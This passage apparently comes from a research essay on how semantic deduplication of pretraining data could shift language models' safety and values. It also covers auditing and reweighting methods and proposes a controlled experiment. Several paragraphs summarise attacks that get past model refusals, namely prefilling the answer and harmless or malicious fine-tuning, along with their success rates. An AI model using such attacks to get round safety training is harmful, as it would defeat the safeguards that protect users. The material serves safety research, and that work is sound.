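O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because dangerous facts are precise and appear in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up these tendencies from many kinds of text. The team also retested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones.

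Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for refusals. A model that has never seen medical terms can learn to refuse whenever a question contains unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words in a hostile context, so a model must have seen examples to recognize it. As evidence, their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

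If these explanations are right, deduplication is unlikely to remove dangerous knowledge, because it normally keeps at least one document from each group of similar ones. It could more easily affect a model's tendencies, which seem to depend on how much of something the model sees and in what context.

### Learning harmful behavior from safe text

A model can also combine harmless facts into something harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. The statement "drug B leads to heart failure" is acceptable because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful because it tells someone how to hurt a person.

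The researchers trained small models (135 million parameters) on different versions of the data. In the filtered version, they removed every harmful reverse statement. The model could still learn to reverse such statements from safe examples, such as "drug A leads to lower blood pressure" and "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A". It could then reverse the statement about drug B in the same way.

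All the models learned to refuse direct requests for harmful information. The team then attacked them, either by writing the first words of the model's answer or by fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

| Treatment of harmful statements in pretraining | Success rate when the attacker starts the answer | Success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
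| Removed, with safety reflections added to the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The last row shows the team's method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. It inserts a short label, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe: Violent", after each passage of the pretraining text so the model learns to check what it has just written. Removing every mention of a harmful effect also stopped nearly all attacks, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9% because the model had lost so much useful information.

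The invented world makes the harmful deduction unusually easy, so these percentages are weak evidence about real models. The experiment does show that training on safe text alone doesn't guarantee safe behavior. In a more realistic test using models with 1.7 billion parameters, malicious fine-tuning raised the attack success rate above 75% for both an ordinary model and the one from *Safety Pretraining*. The rate was 7% for a model trained with safety reflections, but this protection depended on the developer controlling the fine-tuning and the prompt format. Without that control, that model's rate rose to 79.5%.

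Counting harmful documents before and after deduplication may not be enough, because removing harmless ones could also change what a model is able or inclined to do.

### How the changes compare in size

Semantic deduplication often removes more data than these experiments did, but it is much less selective.

| Procedure | Content it targets | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by Tice and colleagues | Discussion of AI | 9.3% of pretraining data removed |
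| Addition by Tice and colleagues | Accounts of well-behaved AI | About 1% of tokens added |
| Filters by Longpre and colleagues | Toxic pages | 2% to 39% removed |
| Addition by Li and colleagues | 4chan posts | Up to 25% of the data |
| Filter by O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 8.4% of pretraining documents removed |
| Semantic deduplication in CuraWeb | Pages similar to other pages | 19.4% of pages removed |

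The total amount of data removed matters less than the change in the share of relevant content. A group's new share is its old share times the fraction of the group kept, divided by the fraction of all data kept.

If a developer applied CuraWeb's procedure to the unfiltered data from *Alignment Pretraining*, 9.3% of which was about AI, the overall survival rate would be 80.6%. In the first row below, the AI documents survive at the same rate as CuraWeb's science and mathematics pages, and in the last row they all survive. The predicted changes in the misalignment rate assume that it rises linearly with the share of AI documents, from the filtered model's rate at 0% to the unfiltered model's rate at 9.3%.

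| Survival rate of AI documents | New share | Predicted change, base model | Predicted change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 7.3% | −3.0 points | −2.1 points |
| 80.6% | 9.3% | none | none |
| 100% | 11.5% | +3.3 points | +2.3 points |

These changes are barely larger than the standard errors of 1 to 2 points from rewording the prompts. If the straight line were roughly right, semantic deduplication would have a small effect on this test, and an experiment with one model of each kind could easily miss it.

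However, it is hard to predict how a change in training data will affect the final model, or even in which direction. Extra accounts of misaligned AI raised the misalignment rate in the base model but lowered it after post-training, and 4chan posts affected toxicity in a similar way. Deduplication could also change the mix of AI documents without changing their share of the data. For example, it might remove hundreds of similar stories about robot uprisings and keep most of the technical articles. None of these experiments tested this kind of change.

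Deduplication could plausibly change a model's values, because large changes in relevant content affected the final models. The evidence isn't enough to predict whether a particular pipeline makes a model safer or less safe.

### When deduplication removes the good examples

Deduplication could have a larger effect if developers run it after adding documents meant to shape a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues generated an average of 2,815 documents about well-behaved AI for each article question. The documents took different forms, such as news reports and film plots, but those for the same question all described a similar situation with the same choice. An embedding model might well place many of them close together.

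If semantic deduplication kept one document in ten, the 5 billion tokens added in pretraining would shrink to 500 million, which might still be enough. In another version of the experiment, the team added only 500 million tokens of these documents, all in a final stage of training, and the misalignment rate after post-training was 14.4%, compared with 12.4% for the full amount. But tokens added at the end seem to affect the base model more strongly, so the same number spread through pretraining might have less effect.

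If deduplication kept only one document per question, about 2 million tokens would remain, far fewer than the team tested. Deduplication could also shrink the set of machine-written refusals and moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining*, since many make similar points about similar requests. Developers can avoid the problem by adding such documents after deduplication, as Tice and colleagues did.

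## Measuring and correcting selection errors

Developers could learn much more about what deduplication removes by adapting three methods from record linkage. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* recommends testing linkage software on cases with known answers, comparing linked with unlinked records, and repeating the linkage with different settings.

### Checking deleted items by hand

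An auditor can randomly sample deleted items and show reviewers each one next to the most similar items still in the dataset. The reviewers decide whether any surviving item makes the deleted one redundant. Checking only the item that triggered the deletion isn't enough, since SemDeDup may have deleted that item too, and a true copy may survive elsewhere.

Suppose reviewers find that 40 of 200 sampled deletions from one group were wrong. The estimated error rate p is 20%, and the 95% interval is roughly

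p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 200, this gives about 14% to 26%. Halving the width of the interval would take a sample four times as large.

A rare group needs its own sample. If the group accounts for 1% of deletions, a random sample of 1,000 deletions contains only about ten from the group. Finding two errors among those ten gives an estimated error rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Sampling 200 deletions directly from the group takes far less work than checking the roughly 20,000 random deletions needed to find that many. An estimate for all deletions must then weight each group by its share of them. If the error rate is 20% in this group and 5% in the other 99% of deletions, the overall rate is 5.15%, not the simple average of 12.5%.

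*Designing An Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review Strategy* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling record pairs for human review by similarity score and ambiguity as well as by demographic group. In a test on about 478,000 candidate pairs, cutting the share that people reviewed from 23% to 7% raised the error in the estimated match rate from 4.2% to 9.3%. The estimates worsened most in the middle of the score range, where true and false matches are mixed.

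Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026), in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, tried to validate a threshold for semantic deduplication in a similar way, but with two language models as reviewers. They sampled 360 of the 220 million possible pairs among about 21,000 questions from the help forum AskUbuntu, taking up to 30 from each of 13 similarity bands. A pair counted as a duplicate only if both models judged that the questions had substantially the same meaning. After weighting for the size of each band, they estimated that duplicates made up 0.3% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.95 and 40% of those above 0.99. They had required 95%, so they rejected every threshold they tested.

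The embedding model explains part of this. In a smaller set of 1,001 questions, it gave every pair a similarity above 0.74, so a high score was weak evidence of duplication. Counting pairs the reviewers disagreed on as non-duplicates also lowered the figures. Even so, a developer who chose 0.95 without checking the matches would not have known that nearly all of them were doubtful.

### Planting known duplicates

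Reviewing matches can't reveal the duplicates that the software missed. Boyd, Guiver and Randall (2016), in *A simple sampling method for estimating the accuracy*, therefore also sample pairs that scored below the cutoff for a match. But true matches with low scores are so rare that a sample may contain none. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021), in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, describe submitting records whose true matches are already known. In one study, researchers linked prisoners' records to a death register. The software missed 36 of the 311 prisoners who were known to have died in prison, so it found about 88% of the true matches.

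An auditor could take several hundred texts from each group, add a paraphrase of each, and count how many pairs the software flags as duplicates. The paraphrases should resemble real duplicates, since easy ones would make the software look better than it is. The auditor could also add pairs that the software must not flag, such as a harmful request and its harmless counterpart.

Planted duplicates can also test the clustering step. When OpenAI deduplicated images for its image generator DALL·E 2, it checked a subset of the data for duplicate pairs that clustering had separated. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that searching within one set of clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and searching within five different sets found 97%.

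Hand checks and planted duplicates together can separate the quantities that a survival rate combines. Suppose a group has 100,000 items and the software deletes 30,000. Reviewers judge 20% of the sampled deletions wrong, which implies 6,000 wrongful deletions and 24,000 correct ones. If the software caught 80% of the planted duplicates, the group originally had about 24,000 / 0.8 = 30,000 surplus copies and 70,000 distinct items. The software wrongly removed about 6,000 / 70,000, or 8.6%, of the distinct items. Uncertainty in the hand check alone puts this share anywhere from about 6% to 11%.

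### Comparing groups and thresholds

The next step is to compare deleted with surviving items by language, topic, dialect and any other available label. With millions of items, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the linkage guide recommends standardized differences, which divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. The guide treats 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

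The standardized difference can understate harm to small groups. Suppose software deletes half of a dataset, and a group makes up 12% of the deleted items and 8% of the surviving ones. The standardized difference is only 0.13, but the software removed 60% of the group's items and 49% of all other items. An audit should therefore also report each group's survival rate.

The group affected by each error also matters. *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023), a study of fairness in record matching, counts each error for the groups of both records. In deduplication, only the deleted item's group loses content, so the auditor should record which item was kept. If posts in a dialect are usually the ones deleted when they match posts in standard English, counting errors by pair would hide that pattern.

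A result at one threshold may not hold at another. The linkage guide shows this with hospital records for 72,817 English babies, which researchers linked to their mothers' records under three settings. They compared how often Black and White mothers had complications recorded at delivery. With the correct links, the odds ratio was 0.98, meaning almost no difference.

| Setting | Missed matches | False matches | Odds ratio, Black vs. White mothers |
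|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.97 |
| High threshold | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.89 |
| Exact agreement only | 51.5% | 0.1% | 0.80 |

The strictest setting made the fewest false matches but produced a spurious difference between the groups (95% interval 0.66 to 0.96).

Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, found that matching software can treat two groups equally at one threshold and unequally at another. They measure bias over the whole range by adding up the gap at every threshold θ:

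bias = ∫ |Φ_b(θ) − Φ_a(θ)| dθ

Here Φ is a rate, such as the share of true matches found, and a and b are the two groups. For deduplication, an auditor could repeat the hand check at similarity thresholds such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 and see whether one group does worse at every threshold.

### Thresholds by group and review of borderline pairs

If an audit finds that one group loses more distinct items, a developer can require higher similarity before removing items from that group. *CuraWeb* made a similar adjustment to its rule-based filters. The usual rules discard pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removes many pages of formulas. Meituan's team lowered the required share from 0.8 to 0.26, dropped or relaxed other rules, and let mathematics, science and code pages skip the rules entirely. The filters then kept 87.3% of documents instead of 32.6%.

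The developer has to decide whether to equalize match rates or error rates across groups. Moslemi and Milani's simpler method adjusts the scores so that the same share of pairs matches in each group, which would be a mistake if one group really had more duplicates. Their other method first estimates which pairs are true matches, then adjusts likely matches and likely non-matches separately, which comes closer to equalizing error rates. Neither method can add information that the embeddings lack, so if the embeddings place a translation and an unrelated text equally close to the original, no threshold will separate them.

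Reviewing borderline pairs can add that information. The developer would send a reviewer only the pairs that score between two thresholds, as in the Fellegi-Sunter model. CuraWeb's voting system, by contrast, only combines more scores from the same embeddings.

Human review is practical for a safety dataset with a few hundred borderline pairs, but not for a web-scale dataset. CuraWeb's semantic step deleted 1.55 billion pages. If 1% of those were borderline and each took a minute to check, the review would take about 258,000 hours. A language model would have to do most of it, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

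### Weighting the survivors

Developers can also make surviving items count for more in training. If a distinct item from group g survives with probability π_g, each surviving item from that group gets the weight

w_g = 1 / π_g

If 80 of 100 distinct texts survive, each survivor gets a weight of 1.25, so together they count as 100. This method compensates for distinct texts that were wrongly deleted, whereas rehydration weights pages by how many copies they had.

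The probability π must refer to distinct items. In the earlier two-group example, the software wrongly removed 5% of group A's distinct items and 20% of group B's, so π is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B. The table compares the results from these values with the results from the groups' overall survival rates, 65% and 74%.

| Weights | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 585,000 | 74,000 | 11.2% |
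| 1 / survival of distinct items | 615,789 | 92,500 | 13.1% |
| 1 / overall survival rate | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |

Weighting by overall survival restores the original shares, which undoes the deduplication. Weighting by the survival of distinct items brings B most of the way to the 14.3% share it would have had without errors. The remaining gap comes from missed copies.

Reweighting cannot restore content that deduplication has removed entirely. Suppose a dialect group has 500 posts about rent and 500 about religion, and deduplication leaves 250 about rent and none about religion. The group's survival rate is 25%, so each remaining post gets a weight of 4. The weighted total is 1,000 again, but every post is about rent. Treating religion as a separate group doesn't help, because its survival rate of zero makes the weight undefined and there are no posts left to weight. Very large weights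 are also a problem because a model that trains on a few texts many times may memorize them. Developers therefore need to keep the deleted items so that they can put some back.

### How OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's data

The best-documented use of such weights is in OpenAI's 2022 account of DALL·E 2, where they corrected for filtering rather than deduplication. OpenAI had trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and set them to catch nearly all such images even if they wrongly flagged many others. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate any rule.

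To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly men, and the filtered model produced almost exclusively men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suspected that women appear in sexualized contexts on the web more often than men do, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

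OpenAI illustrates reweighting with a dataset that is half cat photos and half dog photos. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Doubling the weight of each remaining dog photo restores the balance.

Real images don't come in two labeled groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers of examples from each. An image's weight was

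w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier assigns an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting. If a share s of similar images and a share S of all images survived the filter, those similar images are s/S times as common after filtering as before, so an ideal classifier gives them a weight of S/s.

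OpenAI chose a simple linear classifier on CLIP embeddings because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule. It would then have predicted that every surviving image was certain to pass, and all of them would have received the same weight.

After reweighting, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI lists the words in a different order before and after, so it isn't clear which one ended slightly low. The company also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights and reports that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples, but gives no figures. The weights were meant only to undo the filter's effect, so they left any bias in the original data in place.

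For the next version, OpenAI used less selective filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Unlike weighting, this approach keeps images that the stricter filter would have removed.

### The missing experiment

Audits and weights deal with the dataset. Measuring the effect of semantic deduplication on a language model's values would take a controlled training experiment. One design would start with 200 billion tokens of web text without exact duplicates, and reduce it to 100 billion in four ways:

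| Procedure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Random removal | Shows the effect of having less data |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Shows the effect of removing near-identical text |
| Semantic deduplication | Shows the effect of removing similar meanings |
| Fuzzy, then semantic deduplication | Shows what the semantic step adds in a realistic pipeline |

If a procedure left more than 100 billion tokens, researchers would remove the excess at random. They would train each model for one pass over its data, repeat this with several random seeds, and vary the clustering between runs. All the models would then get the same post-training. Before and after post-training, researchers would test the models on refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless requests that resemble them, political balance, and choices in scenarios about AI systems, using several wordings for each.

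Existing projects come close. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 versions of pretraining data, using up to 100 billion tokens and three seeds. The versions differ in sources, deduplication and filtering, but none isolates semantic deduplication, and the team tested only the models' abilities. It has released the models, so other researchers could test their values without training new ones. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* compares deduplication methods by training a 30-billion-parameter model on each version of the data for 295 billion tokens, but it doesn't include semantic deduplication and reports only task accuracy.

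Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, show why ordinary benchmarks can't replace tests of values. They selected web text whose word frequencies resembled those of seven benchmarks, then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens, using three seeds. With one source dataset, stricter selection steadily raised accuracy on those seven benchmarks but had no consistent effect on four others. Language could matter too, since *FineWeb2* reports that the benefit of fuzzy deduplication varied greatly between languages, with no clear relation to how much text each language had.

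### Cost, labels and definitions

The most obvious objection is cost, which depends on how many runs the experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two procedures, each needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most of their tests for some datasets. At that level, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 7 runs per procedure, and a 2-point difference about 16. Averages over many tests can be steadier. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.5 points over three seeds, though its score on a grammar test varied by 1.6. Tests of values might vary more or less than either.

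Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Twenty-eight runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²² operations, about three-quarters of what Tice and colleagues used to pretrain and midtrain a single 6.9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen runs per procedure would take about 1.7 times as much compute as training that model did. Compute is therefore a good reason not to run the full experiment at commercial scale, but it is a weak reason not to run it with 1-billion-parameter models.

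The results might not apply to larger models, because Kazdan and colleagues found that what acts as a duplicate depends on the model. A sensible compromise would be to run all four procedures on small models, then repeat the most informative comparison on a few larger ones.

Unreliable group labels are a more serious problem for audits. Suppose 1% of documents belong to a group, and a classifier finds 80% of them but also mislabels 2% of all other documents. Only 29% of the documents it labels will really belong to the group. If the group's true survival rate is 50% and everyone else's is 80%, the labeled documents will have a survival rate of about 71%, so the measured gap will be about 9 points instead of 30. Labeling errors can also create a false gap if the mislabeled documents are mostly spam, which deduplication removes more often. Reviewers can reduce both problems by checking the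 labels in their samples. The training experiment avoids them because it compares whole models and doesn't use labels for the training documents.

People also disagree about what counts as a duplicate. When seven reviewers in a test by Boyd and colleagues judged whether records belonged to the same person, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.60. For texts, the definition of a duplicate and the embedding model can greatly change the result. Spiesberger and colleagues examined 128,408 pairs of training and test items and suggest a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, while Jayraj and colleagues found no acceptable threshold even at 0.995.

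Stating the purpose of an audit narrows disagreement about what counts as a duplicate. Auditors can also report error rates under a strict and a lenient definition, and treat a gap between groups as more credible if it appears under both. The training experiment doesn't require an agreed definition, because it tests how a procedure affects the model, whether or not the removed items are really duplicates.
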